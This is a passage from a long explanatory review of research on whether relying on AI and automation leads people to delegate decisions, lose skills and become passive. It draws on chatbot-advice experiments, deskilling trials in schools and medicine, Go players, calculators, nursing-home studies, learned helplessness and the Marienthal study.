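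In the second experiment, half of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. They opened the chatbot for 50 per cent of the puzzles, compared with 54 per cent for participants without the deadline. A deadline might be expected to increase use if people consult AI mainly to save effort, but perhaps it did not because asking a question also takes time. People who trusted AI more were more likely to use the chatbot and to follow its answers. In the first experiment, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were better at rejecting the chatbot's mistakes.

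The third experiment tested whether money and feedback would make people more careful. Half of its 450 participants received 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent in the other group, but still accepted it more often than not. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, so they were better at telling good advice from bad. Because the same people received both the payments and the feedback, the experiment cannot show which made the difference.

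Shaw and Nave counted right and wrong answers, while Marcoccia and colleagues tested whether access to AI also changes people's willingness to leave a question unanswered. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants could always leave a question blank or say they did not know. The researchers chose an AI model that got these questions wrong almost every time, so relying on it could not improve anyone's results.

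In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, while people who could consult it declined only 6 per cent. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with wrong answers saved in advance, and the figures were 44 per cent and 3 per cent. Across the experiments without payment for accuracy, people with access to AI answered 9 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 28 per cent for people without it. Some people with access must therefore have given up correct answers they would have reached alone. Confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 in the one experiment that measured it.

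The last three experiments also tested the effect of paying for accuracy. Some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining. The results below are from the version that reminded people of this rule before every question.

| | Declined to answer | Answered correctly | Requests for AI advice, out of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 32% | 28% | – |
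| No AI, payment | 41% | 27% | – |
| AI, no payment | 2% | 11% | 5.27 |
| AI, payment | 8% | 16% | 4.53 |

Payment made people ask for advice less often, and those with access to AI gave more correct answers. It also made people decline more questions, but those with access still declined far fewer than those without, which cost them money. On these averages, a person with access to AI would lose about 36 cents over the six questions, and a person without it about 3 cents. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payment on people's readiness to decline, but they found no clear sign of this in any of the three experiments. They concluded that people could still withhold judgement but were less willing to.

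In the final experiment, the advice appeared automatically. Without payment, people who saw the advice declined to answer 1 per cent of the questions, while people who saw none declined 35 per cent. Showing advice automatically could hardly have reduced this figure more than optional advice did, because optional advice had already brought it close to zero.

Film trivia is an unusual test because few people mind getting a detail such as a turtle's colour wrong, and nobody can work it out by reasoning. Participants also did not learn whether their answers were right, so they could not find out how bad the advice was. Marcoccia and colleagues have not tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the advice is usually correct. If they do, the habit would do little harm on most questions but a great deal on the few where the system presents a wrong answer as certain,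 as with the clerk's unread invoices.

### Delegation in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of harmful delegation in ordinary use of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, by analysing 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic at the time. To protect privacy, AI models classified the conversations and summarised groups of similar ones, so the researchers did not read individual users' messages.

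The researchers counted a person as disempowered in a situation if the person's beliefs were inaccurate, or if their value judgements or actions did not reflect their own values. Because a transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They looked for conversations in which the chatbot could distort a user's view of reality, the user left moral judgements to it, or the user left personal decisions and actions to it. The models rated each kind of potential as absent, mild, moderate or severe. Asking whether to send a message now would count as mild delegated action, and handing over many decisions in different parts of life would count as severe. More than 95 per cent of the ratings were within one level of a human rater's, which is a fairly lenient test on a four-level scale.

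Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort a user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 such cases daily. The other two kinds each appeared in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8 per cent) than in those about software (less than 1 per cent).

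In some of the conversations about relationships, users asked for the exact words to send to a partner, sent them and came back for the next message. A few later said they regretted it, writing things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent of conversations. They regard this as a minimum, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never tell it.

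The study provides evidence about harmful delegation in personal matters but very little about how many decisions people hand over in total, so its low rates do not show that people seldom delegate. A programmer who accepts a thousand lines of code without reading them has delegated a great deal, but the researchers would count this as disempowerment only if it conflicted with the programmer's values. They also treat the loss of a skill as disempowering only if people need that skill to understand the world or to act on their values.

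In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got approving ratings more often than average, for all three kinds of disempowerment. Approval fell well below average when there were signs that users had actually acted or judged against their own values, which often included expressions of regret. It stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false.

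Sharma and colleagues suggest that users' short-term preferences may conflict with their longer-term interests, but they also allow that people may robustly want to defer. The ratings can't show which is right, because users rated whole conversations and never saw what a less directive chatbot would have said. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. This could mean that people were delegating more, or that different people had begun to leave ratings.

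### Why people keep decisions for themselves

Older research found that people often refuse to delegate even when it would benefit them. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey let participants bet on either a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Participants who had watched the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even though its forecasts had been better than the person's. The same researchers later found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

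Other experiments found the opposite tendency. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore showed that people gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and among people with forecasting experience. The same person can therefore have both tendencies, and might prefer a machine's advice to a stranger's but still prefer to make the decision.

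Some people will give up money to keep a choice. *The Intrinsic Value of Choice* (Sebastian Bobadilla-Suarez, Cass Sunstein and Tali Sharot, 2017) describes a simple task with money at stake, in which participants could choose for themselves or delegate to an adviser. They delegated less often than they needed to to earn the most money, and overconfidence did not explain why. This is hard to reconcile with a scenario in which people hand over every decision as soon as a machine can make it better than they can.

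The chatbot experiments contain some evidence of the same reluctance. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants consulted the chatbot once or not at all, although it was free and always available. In the experiments on film details, by contrast, people who could ask for advice did so for about five of the six questions. This may be because people can try to solve a puzzle but can't work out the colour of a turtle they don't remember. If so, people may delegate most readily when they have little judgement of their own to use, and keep more of the decisions they feel able to make.

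It is less clear that seeing mistakes still puts people off. Beacock and colleagues studied 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore who used chatbots every day in 2025, through video diaries and interviews of about two hours in their homes and offices. One business owner was using a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. The chatbot failed ten hours before the meeting and she had to make the presentation herself, but she kept using it. A medical student who had received a false figure in some investment advice said he had never trusted the chatbot, so it could not lose his trust. But the researchers recruited only daily users, so they would have missed anyone who had stopped using chatbots because of such mistakes.

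These users stayed loyal mostly because they felt more capable. They said AI helped them finish tasks, organise their thoughts, understand their emotions and deal with other people. A flight attendant credited it with helping her become a DJ, and the father of an autistic boy said he could now judge whether a clinician was worth consulting. People in unstable circumstances tended to use AI for more parts of their lives and to report the largest gains, while people who felt secure and confident used it more narrowly, and some reported no gain. If the users' accounts are accurate, much of what looks like giving up control from the outside helped them pursue their own aims.

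Beacock and colleagues acknowledge that feeling more capable does not show that users are more capable. Google, which sells its own chatbot, paid for the study. Many of the same users also worried about how their AI use was affecting them. One woman enjoyed longer lunches because AI had shortened her work, but said she did not want to become too reliant on it. A man who valued AI's help with data analysis caught himself about to ask a chatbot for a simple sum, and told himself to do it in his head.

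## Does relying on a system weaken the ability to decide without it?

The third claim in the chain is that people become less able to make a decision themselves after handing it over. This seems intuitive, since they stop practising. Engineers worried about it decades before chatbots existed, because the operators of automatic plants still had to take control when the machinery failed.

### The irony of automation

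The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that the more advanced an automatic control system is, the more may depend on its human operator. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to the operator, who mostly watches the machine and takes over when something goes wrong. An emergency calls for unusual actions, so the operator needs more skill than usual, but has had no practice during months of watching. Even a former expert may by then be a beginner again. The operator may overcorrect, making the process swing above and below its target, and may be unable to tell whether a strange reading comes from the original fault or from the last correction.

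Bainbridge thought that knowledge fades in the same way. People recall quickly what they use often, and they come to understand a plant by acting on it and seeing what happens. Operators of manual plants might arrive 15 minutes or more before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone responding to an alarm has no time for this. Watching is also hard in itself, because after about half an hour even highly motivated people can no longer attend effectively to a display on which very little happens.

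The most reliable systems may therefore need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in. Bainbridge also reported a concern that former manual operators were running the automatic plants of the time with skills that later operators could not be expected to have. Such a plant could run safely for a generation and then become dangerous when those operators retired.

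Bainbridge did not measure anyone's decline. Stephen Casner and colleagues came closer in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), in which sixteen airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. Their hand flying was mostly sound, even among pilots who said they rarely practised it. They had more trouble with mental tasks that computers usually handled, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. Nobody had tested the same pilots years earlier, so the experiment can't show how much they had lost. But it suggests that the judgement a supervisor needs may suffer more than manual skill.

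People can also do badly without a system because they never learned the skill, or because they still have it but make less effort once the help is gone. Neither is deskilling, since no skill has been lost. Most recent experiments on AI measure failure to learn or loss of effort, so they are weaker evidence about deskilling than their headlines suggest.

### After ten minutes of help

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials, with 1,222 people, that tested participants immediately after an AI assistant was taken away. In the first trial, 354 people recruited online worked through 15 fraction problems. For the first 12, 191 of them had a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-5, and the other 163 had no help. The chatbot already had each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy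 the reply. The researchers then removed it without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Pay did not depend on the answers, and anyone could skip a problem without penalty.

The second trial used a similar design with 667 people, and the third gave 201 people questions about short texts. The table shows results on the final three problems, after the researchers excluded some participants.

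| Trial | People analysed | Solved, after losing AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after losing AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first trial is probably too large because of how the researchers excluded participants. To limit the analysis to people who could do basic fractions, they removed anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, along with anyone who failed an attention check. But people with the chatbot could solve three problems without knowing any fractions. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people without AI (26 per cent) and only 6 of the 191 with it (3 per cent), so they took out many of the weakest people from only the group without AI. If everyone excluded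 had scored zero on the final problems, which is an extreme assumption, including them would bring both groups to about 55 per cent and eliminate the gap.

Liu and colleagues recognised the problem and designed the second trial to avoid it. Everyone first did three easy problems without AI, which the researchers used to decide whom to exclude. This removed about 12 per cent of the people with AI and 13 per cent of those without. The researchers also gave the people without AI a panel of worked examples and took it away before the final problems, so that both groups lost something from the screen. The gap in problems solved fell to six points, which is still unlikely to be due to chance. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant, though it was in the reading trial, where the researchers also counted any answer given within five seconds as a skip.

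At the end of the second trial, the participants who had AI reported how they had used it. The 61 per cent who had mainly asked for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76 per cent, about the same as the comparison group, who never had AI. Participants chose how to use the chatbot, and those who asked for answers may have been less interested or less able from the start, so these results don't establish that asking for answers is harmful or that asking for hints is safe. The 12 per cent who said they hadn't used the chatbot at all solved 89 per cent, far more than the comparison group, although both had worked unaided. Most likely, unusually keen or capable people chose not to use the chatbot. The groups had similar scores on the three easy problems, but those problems were too easy to separate them well.

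People without AI had just worked through 11 problems by themselves, while many of those with AI had copied answers. The two groups therefore came to the test with different amounts of practice, so even the six-point gap does not mean that anyone forgot how to do fractions. Among those who had asked for answers, the share of problems solved was 11 points lower on the final problems than on the easy ones at the start, but the final problems were harder.

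Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so working alone feels like more effort and people become more likely to ask for help again. They did not test this explanation. They also don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days, or whether it builds up with daily use or wears off.

### Learning something new

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised experiment that compared giving students answers with giving them hints. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the experiment involved nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. In four 90-minute sessions, some students practised mathematics with their textbooks and notes, some with a plain GPT-4 chatbot, and some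 with a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions.

Students with a plain chatbot did 48 per cent better on the practice problems than students with textbooks, and those with a version that gave hints did 127 per cent better. All of them then took an exam without AI. Those who had used the plain chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than the textbook group, though they did not think they had learned less. Those who had used the version with hints scored about the same as the textbook group.

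The kind of help therefore made a difference that the students' own choices cannot explain. But the hint-giving chatbot was also more accurate because it had the teachers' notes on each problem, which may explain part of the difference. The hints led to a very large improvement in practice but no extra learning. Students took the exam in the same session as the practice, so the trial did not measure what they remembered a month later.

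Trained professionals can also learn less when they use AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Tamkin works for Anthropic, and Shen did the research on an Anthropic fellowship, but the assistant was OpenAI's GPT-4o. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

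The developers with AI scored about four points lower on the 27-point quiz, which the researchers reported as a 17 per cent difference. They were not significantly faster on average, because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. All of them finished both tasks, while four of the 26 developers without AI did not. The largest gap in quiz scores was on questions about finding errors in code. Developers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone.

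Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the developers at work. Four who left all the coding to the assistant were the fastest, at 19.5 minutes, and averaged 39 per cent on the quiz. Seven who asked only about concepts took 22 minutes and averaged 65 per cent. Two who had the assistant write the code and then questioned it about the result averaged 86 per cent. With groups this small, the pattern is only suggestive, and again the participants had chosen for themselves how to use the assistant. The trial shows that people can finish a job with a new tool without learning much about it, which is also common without AI. Because it lasted only about an hour, it does not show whether they would have caught up after a few weeks of using Trio.

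In a fourth setting, access to AI improved students' later work without it. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates 35 minutes to learn about blockchains, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay about it. Some could use any AI tool, and about two-thirds of them did. On a test without AI straight afterwards, students allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the rest, who averaged 56 per cent. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead. They also wrote better unaided essays in the second week, with a clearer style and more relevant content.

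The students used AI most often for explanations. They spent 12 per cent less time writing than the students without it and 10 per cent more time reading and searching, so AI replaced work that may have taught them little. Contractor and Reyes found that students who had the chatbot write for them produced better essays in the first session but lost the whole advantage in the second. Some students with AI broke the rules during the first test, but the researchers estimate that this explains at most a modest part of the gain.

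Much of the disagreement between these trials may come from differences in what they tested. Contractor and Reyes mainly tested what students knew about a subject, and a clear explanation can teach facts quickly. The mathematics and coding trials tested skills, which usually take practice. Deciding well depends on both, since a patient choosing between two treatments needs facts about each and some experience of weighing risks.

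### Two and a half years in Chinese schools

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) proposes that studies of lost skill should test people without help, after a delay, and on tasks different from those they practised. Few of the trials do all three, and none lasts more than a few weeks. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) covers 30 months, using homework and exam records for 26,811 secondary-school students in one Chinese county.

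In June 2025 the students reported when they had first used generative AI, after their teachers had told them to check the registration dates in their apps. The researchers compared the change in each student's marks after that date with the change over the same months among students who had never used AI. After six months of use, homework marks had risen by 18 per cent and the time per assignment had fallen from 64 to 45 minutes, but marks in monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20 per cent. Marks in the entrance exams for high school and university fell more slowly, and after about two years were down by 24 and 18 per cent respectively.

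About four-fifths of the AI users finished their homework much faster than even the quickest students without AI, which suggests that they were copying answers. Most of the loss in exam marks was in this group. Users who spent as long on their homework as non-users got similar exam marks, and their earlier marks give no sign that they had been better students.

This is the best evidence so far that the losses can grow over time, but it doesn't come from a randomised trial. The comparison is fair only if the two groups' marks would have moved in parallel without AI. A student who starts using AI out of boredom with school, or after getting a first phone, might have had falling marks anyway. The two-year results also depend on students who had started by the middle of 2023, when very few in the county used AI, and such early users may be unusual. The losses are also very large for a change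 in study habits, though Strömberg and colleagues point out that they look about half as large on the scale most other studies use.

The researchers also found some sign of recovery. Students who had used AI for five months had exam marks about 25 per cent lower in early 2023, but about 16 per cent lower by June 2025. The loss also shrank when the researchers followed the same group of early users. Students or their teachers may have learned to use AI less harmfully. This is weak evidence against the claim that the decline never corrects itself, although most of the loss remained.

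Much of the other research on AI in education is poor. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) describes an audit of 39 papers that pool the results of earlier studies. All 39 favoured AI, and the audit found serious flaws in the research. Walker, Fesler and colleagues were stricter in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (AI Hub for Education, 2026), a review that Stanford University published in November. Only 52 of the 1,686 papers in their collection could test cause and effect, though this was up from 20 in March. According to *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (Schwartz, 2026), an Education Week article about the review, students generally learned more when AI explained things or gave them practice than when it did the work, but neither use helped consistently. Only five of the new studies of students took place in American schools, and Walker, Fesler and colleagues warn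 against generalising from them.

### Skills that people already had

Schoolchildren who copy their homework fail to learn. The long-run scenarios also depend on capable adults losing skills they already have, and there is much less evidence of that.

The most widely cited study concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to mark suspicious growths. The centres used it only on some days, and the paper compares examinations done without AI in the three months before its arrival with those in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after.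 The true fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The patients in the later period were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the result.

The doctors' workload also rose after Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, because the four centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Eligible examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may search less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each doctor spent looking. With AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients. This was also lower than before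 AI arrived, although the difference could be chance. Heavier workloads or different patients would lower detection rates both with and without AI. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who advised caution about concluding that AI alone was responsible.

If AI did cause the fall, it seems unlikely that doctors lost in three months an ability they had built up over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to a system's support become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. Doctors who have stopped concentrating could presumably start again, perhaps after seeing these results, without the retraining they would need if they had lost the skill.

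In a longer study, Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one centre for three years and compared more than 4,700 colonoscopies. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial published with the study in 2025, reports that doctors who used AI got no worse at examinations without it. Those who were already good at finding adenomas improved, and those who were less good stayed about the same. The research team included developers of the AI system, and one centre may not be typical. Still, the study's length makes it better evidence about lasting effects than a three-month study at four centres.

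The evidence on satellite navigation is also suggestive but not conclusive. Dahmani and Bohbot linked GPS use to worse spatial memory, and among the few drivers they retested, those who had used GPS more in the meantime had declined more steeply. Heavy users rated their own sense of direction no worse than other drivers rated theirs, so Dahmani and Bohbot argued that GPS had weakened their memory, rather than that poor navigators had turned to GPS. That argument depends on people knowing how good their sense of direction is.

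Other research shows that practice can build this ability in adults. Katherine Woollett and Eleanor Maguire (2011) followed 79 people who were training as London taxi drivers, which meant memorising the city's streets over several years. In those who qualified, grey matter increased in the rear part of the hippocampus, a brain region important for spatial memory. It did not increase in those who failed or in people who had never trained. The ability may also weaken without practice, but the study did not follow anyone who stopped driving.

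### Go players who improved

Professional players of the board game Go got better after machines overtook them. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and within a few years anyone could study with a program stronger than any human. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a Go program to estimate how each move changed the player's chance of winning, compared with the move the program would have chosen.

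Go players made markedly better decisions after the superhuman programs appeared. They also tried more previously unrecorded moves, and these were better than earlier novel moves. A program graded the decisions, so players could have raised their scores simply by copying its style, although a program that beats every human is about as good a judge of Go moves as anyone has.

Professional Go players have to play their matches without help. They use the programs beforehand to explore positions and find their mistakes, so the machine adds to their practice instead of replacing it. They also enjoy the game, make a living from it and find out after every match how well they decided. An accountant who uses AI to finish a tax return has no equivalent of the match. The Go results show that people need not decline once machines surpass them, but they are limited evidence about people who use a machine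 to get a job done. The mathematics and coding trials are a closer guide for those people.

### Plato and the pocket calculator

People have made similar predictions about older technologies. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, written in the fourth century BC, Socrates tells a story in which the god Theuth presents writing to the Egyptian king Thamus as an aid to memory and wisdom. Thamus replies that people who rely on writing will stop exercising their memories, and that by reading a great deal without being taught they will seem wise while remaining mostly ignorant.

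Thamus was probably right that writing would lead people to memorise less. Very few people today can recite a long epic poem, as performers in cultures without writing learned to do. Edutopia's *Powerful Studies to Read on Artificial Intelligence* makes the modern objection that such fears keep proving groundless, listing writing, printed books, television, calculators and computers as supposed threats that are now behind us. Its claim that writing did not compromise memory is too generous to writing. But Thamus missed how much people would gain, including geometry, history and Plato's dialogues, all of which are hard to develop or preserve by memory alone.

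Thamus's other complaint was that readers would mistake access to knowledge for knowledge, and it fits the recent experiments better. The Turkish students did not notice that they had learned less, and Shaw and Nave's participants became more confident when they could consult a chatbot, even though it was often wrong. People who don't notice that they have lost a skill have no reason to start practising it again.

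Calculators are a better test because researchers studied them while schools were adopting them. Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart pooled 79 studies in 1986 and found that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons generally kept their pencil-and-paper skills. The exception was in fourth grade, at about age nine, when sustained use seemed to hinder average pupils. Aimee Ellington pooled 54 later studies in 2003 and found that pupils' skills improved when they could use calculators in both lessons and tests, and did not suffer when they could use them only in lessons.

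These results are evidence against a general rule that a tool weakens the ability it replaces. But they come from schools that kept teaching arithmetic, so pupils who used calculators still had to practise it. Calculator users also have to work out which numbers to divide and whether the answer makes sense. A chatbot can read the question, choose the method, do the sum and explain the result, and a pupil who uses it for all of that doesn't practise any part of the problem.

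### Skills that move

A more radical reply is that taking away the tool makes the test unfair. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe Inga, who remembers that a museum is on 53rd Street, and Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and looks up the address in a notebook he always carries. They argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so it should count as part of his mind. Testing Otto without it would be like testing Inga after removing part of her brain. On this view, people who think with AI are still as able to decide as before, but part of that ability is now outside their heads, so a fair test would measure how well the person and the system decide together.

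Clark and Chalmers attached conditions to their argument. Otto's notebook is always to hand, he trusts it without hesitation, and he wrote down its contents because he had accepted them himself. A chatbot meets the first two conditions for some users but usually fails the last, because it produces claims and recommendations the user has never considered. The company that runs it can also change it overnight. The argument works better for a person's own notes and calendar than for advice from a system that someone else controls.

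Even if the argument is entirely right, the worry about dependence remains. If a system is part of someone's mind, losing it is an injury, and people who could lose it through a power cut or a price rise are more vulnerable than people who keep the ability in their heads.

A more modest version of the reply, which needs no theory of the mind, is that when a machine takes over one task, people get better at the next one. Shen and Tamkin give the example of accounting software, which freed accountants from calculation and let them look for better bookkeeping and tax strategies. An accountant today may add columns more slowly than one did in 1950 and still be much better at the job.

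This can work with AI only if there is a next task that the machine does not also take over. The usual candidate is judging the machine's output, which requires finding errors. Shen and Tamkin's developers fell furthest behind in that skill, and those who had made and fixed their own mistakes were better at it. Bainbridge's operators had the same difficulty because they could no longer practise the work they were supposed to supervise. People may be able to learn supervision directly, by checking many examples and being told which ones were wrong. But if the skill depends on years of doing the work, it will not simply transfer to people who have never done it.

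## Would people with little left to decide become passive?

People can stop wanting to make decisions while still being able to. A retired chef who orders a takeaway every night may still cook superbly, and would probably start again if the restaurants closed. A chef who had lost the skill could not, even if she wanted to. The third claim in the chain combines loss of willingness with loss of ability, but the two need different evidence. An exam without AI shows little about willingness, because the people taking it are told what to do and have a reason to do it. The finding that people persisted less after ten minutes of AI help is more relevant, but it came from short exercises with nothing at stake. To detect unwillingness, researchers have to leave people free and see what they start by themselves.

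Giving up one kind of decision is not enough to make someone passive. A man who lets a system choose his insurance and spends the evening running a choir has only got rid of a chore. The long-run scenarios would come true only if the loss of initiative spread across most of people's lives.

No one has observed a society in which machines met people's needs and left them little to decide. The closest evidence comes from people who lost some of what a job or an independent life provides, or no longer needed it.

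| People | Income | Social standing | Daily routine | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing-home residents | Varies | Often lower | Staff set much of it | Many lost |
| Unemployed workers in the 1930s | Far lower | Lower | Mostly lost, for men | Kept, with little money to act on them |
| Retired people with a good pension | Secure | Mostly kept | Partly lost | Kept |
| Lottery winners | Higher | Kept | Lost only if they stop work | More than before |
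| People with a guaranteed income | Higher | Kept | Mostly kept | More than before |
| The imagined society | Secure | Unknown | Unknown | Few left |

Of these cases, only nursing-home residents have lost control over many of their decisions, and they have usually lost their health and their home too. The other cases mainly show what people do when they cannot work or no longer need to.

### Choices in a nursing home

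The psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin suspected that nursing-home residents were frail partly because they lived in a "virtually decision-free environment". *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976) describes their experiment at a home in Connecticut. The administrator told residents on one floor that they were responsible for themselves, offered them choices and gave them each a plant to look after. She told residents on another floor that the staff were responsible for them, and the staff looked after their plants. The residents with more choice became more alert and active than the others, and their general sense of well-being improved.

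Rodin and Langer returned 18 months later and reported that the benefits had lasted and that fewer residents had died on the floor with more choice. The psychologist Christopher Green (2014), in a message to a mailing list for psychology teachers, gives the figures as 7 deaths among 47 residents (15 per cent) on that floor and 13 among 44 (30 per cent) on the other.

The researchers had made a mistake in testing whether this difference could be due to chance. A year later they published a correction, which Mike Hall quotes in *Hotels and houseplants*, an article for a sceptics' magazine. They reduced the test statistic from 3.14 to 1.73 and called the result "only marginally significant". On Green's figures, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 8 times in 100. Hall concludes that there was no effect on deaths, but a study this small could easily have missed one. He also notes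 that other researchers have cited the original paper more than 900 times and the correction perhaps three times.

The study's design is a bigger problem than its arithmetic. Langer and Rodin assigned whole floors rather than individuals, so they were comparing two groups, not 91 independent people. Hall points out that one floor might have had more sunshine or better staff. The happiness measure covered only 45 residents, with 51 per cent not responding, according to *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)* in the World Database of Happiness. Residents received the speech, the choices and the plant together, so nobody can tell which of them helped.

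Later experiments mostly tested variations of the idea. George Banziger and Sharon Roush (1983) used bird feeders instead of plants and again found benefits from giving residents responsibility. Richard Schulz (1976) arranged for students to visit people in a retirement home. Residents who chose the visit times did better than those who had unannounced visits or none, but so did residents who only knew the times in advance, so predictability may have mattered as much as choice. Both groups that had benefited declined after the visits stopped. *The distinctiveness of human aging II* cites a more recent case in which a home became more "resident-directed" and adverse health events fell, though the home also changed its layout and routines.

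Langer and Rodin's result, if correct, suggests that people who make few decisions become passive, but also that a few small choices can make them more active again within weeks. A society that noticed this passivity might therefore not find it hard to reverse.

### Helplessness in animals

Another line of research, which began by accident in an American laboratory in the 1960s, seemed to show that living things learn to be passive. *From helplessness to controllability*, a history of the research, describes how dogs first received 64 electric shocks that they could not avoid, each paired with a tone. Later, in a different box, they could stop a shock by jumping over a low hurdle. Dogs that had not received the earlier shocks learned this easily, but most of the shocked dogs did not.

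Steven Maier and Martin Seligman then compared dogs that could switch the shocks off with dogs that received the same shocks but could not. Only the second group tended to become passive. Maier and Seligman inferred that these dogs had learned that nothing they did made a difference, and called this learned helplessness. According to *Trauma-Informed Design of Supported Housing*, a review of research on trauma, people exposed to loud noise they cannot stop behave similarly.

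In 2016 Maier and Seligman reversed their explanation. Studies of the brain, mostly in rats, had persuaded them that passivity is an automatic, unlearned response to prolonged adversity, and that animals instead learn that they have control. Circuits in the front of the brain detect control and suppress the passive response, and the experience of control also protects the animal when it later meets other adversity. *Is Learned Helplessness Learned*, a commentary on the revision, argues that the evidence does not yet rule out the original theory, and *Learned helplessness and learned controllability*, a 2025 review, still describes helplessness as learned.

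The original theory fits the long-run scenarios better than the revised one. If animals become passive by learning that their actions have no effect, people might learn the same lesson from machines that give them good things whatever they do. In the revised theory, passivity requires pain or stress first, and the comfortable scenarios contain little of either. But if people have to learn that they can control events, as in the revised theory, children who grow up with few decisions might never learn it, and might then give up easily if the machines failed. This is speculation, since none of these experiments raised animals in comfort.

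One older experiment did use rewards. In 1972 Engberg and colleagues gave some pigeons free grain and made others press a pedal for it. The birds given free grain later took longer to learn to peck a lit key. The researchers tentatively called this "learned laziness", but slower learning does not show that the birds had lost the wish to act.

### A village without work

Marienthal, a village near Vienna, lost its textile factory in 1929. Researchers studied it from November 1931 to May 1932, by which time unemployment had affected about three-quarters of its families, according to the University of Graz's *The Marienthal Study*. They found mostly resignation, although many Marxists of the time expected such hardship to make workers rebel. Clavey (2019) shows that the researchers were taking part in a debate within Austrian Marxism.

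*Marienthal* (1933), by Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, describes unemployed people who had far more free time than before and did less with it. Nobody tended the park, although almost everyone had time to. Loans from the workers' library fell by 49 per cent between 1929 and 1931, even though it abolished its borrowing charge. A serious socialist newspaper lost 60 per cent of its subscribers despite a cheap rate for the unemployed, while a lighter paper with the same politics and a higher price lost only 27 per cent.

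The researchers hid at a window and counted how often people stopped as they walked along the main street. Thirty-nine of 68 men stopped at least three times, but only 3 of 32 women did. Men who filled in hourly records of their day could often remember little besides getting up, eating and going to bed. One man wrote only "In the meantime midday comes around" for ten to eleven, and nothing for the next hour.

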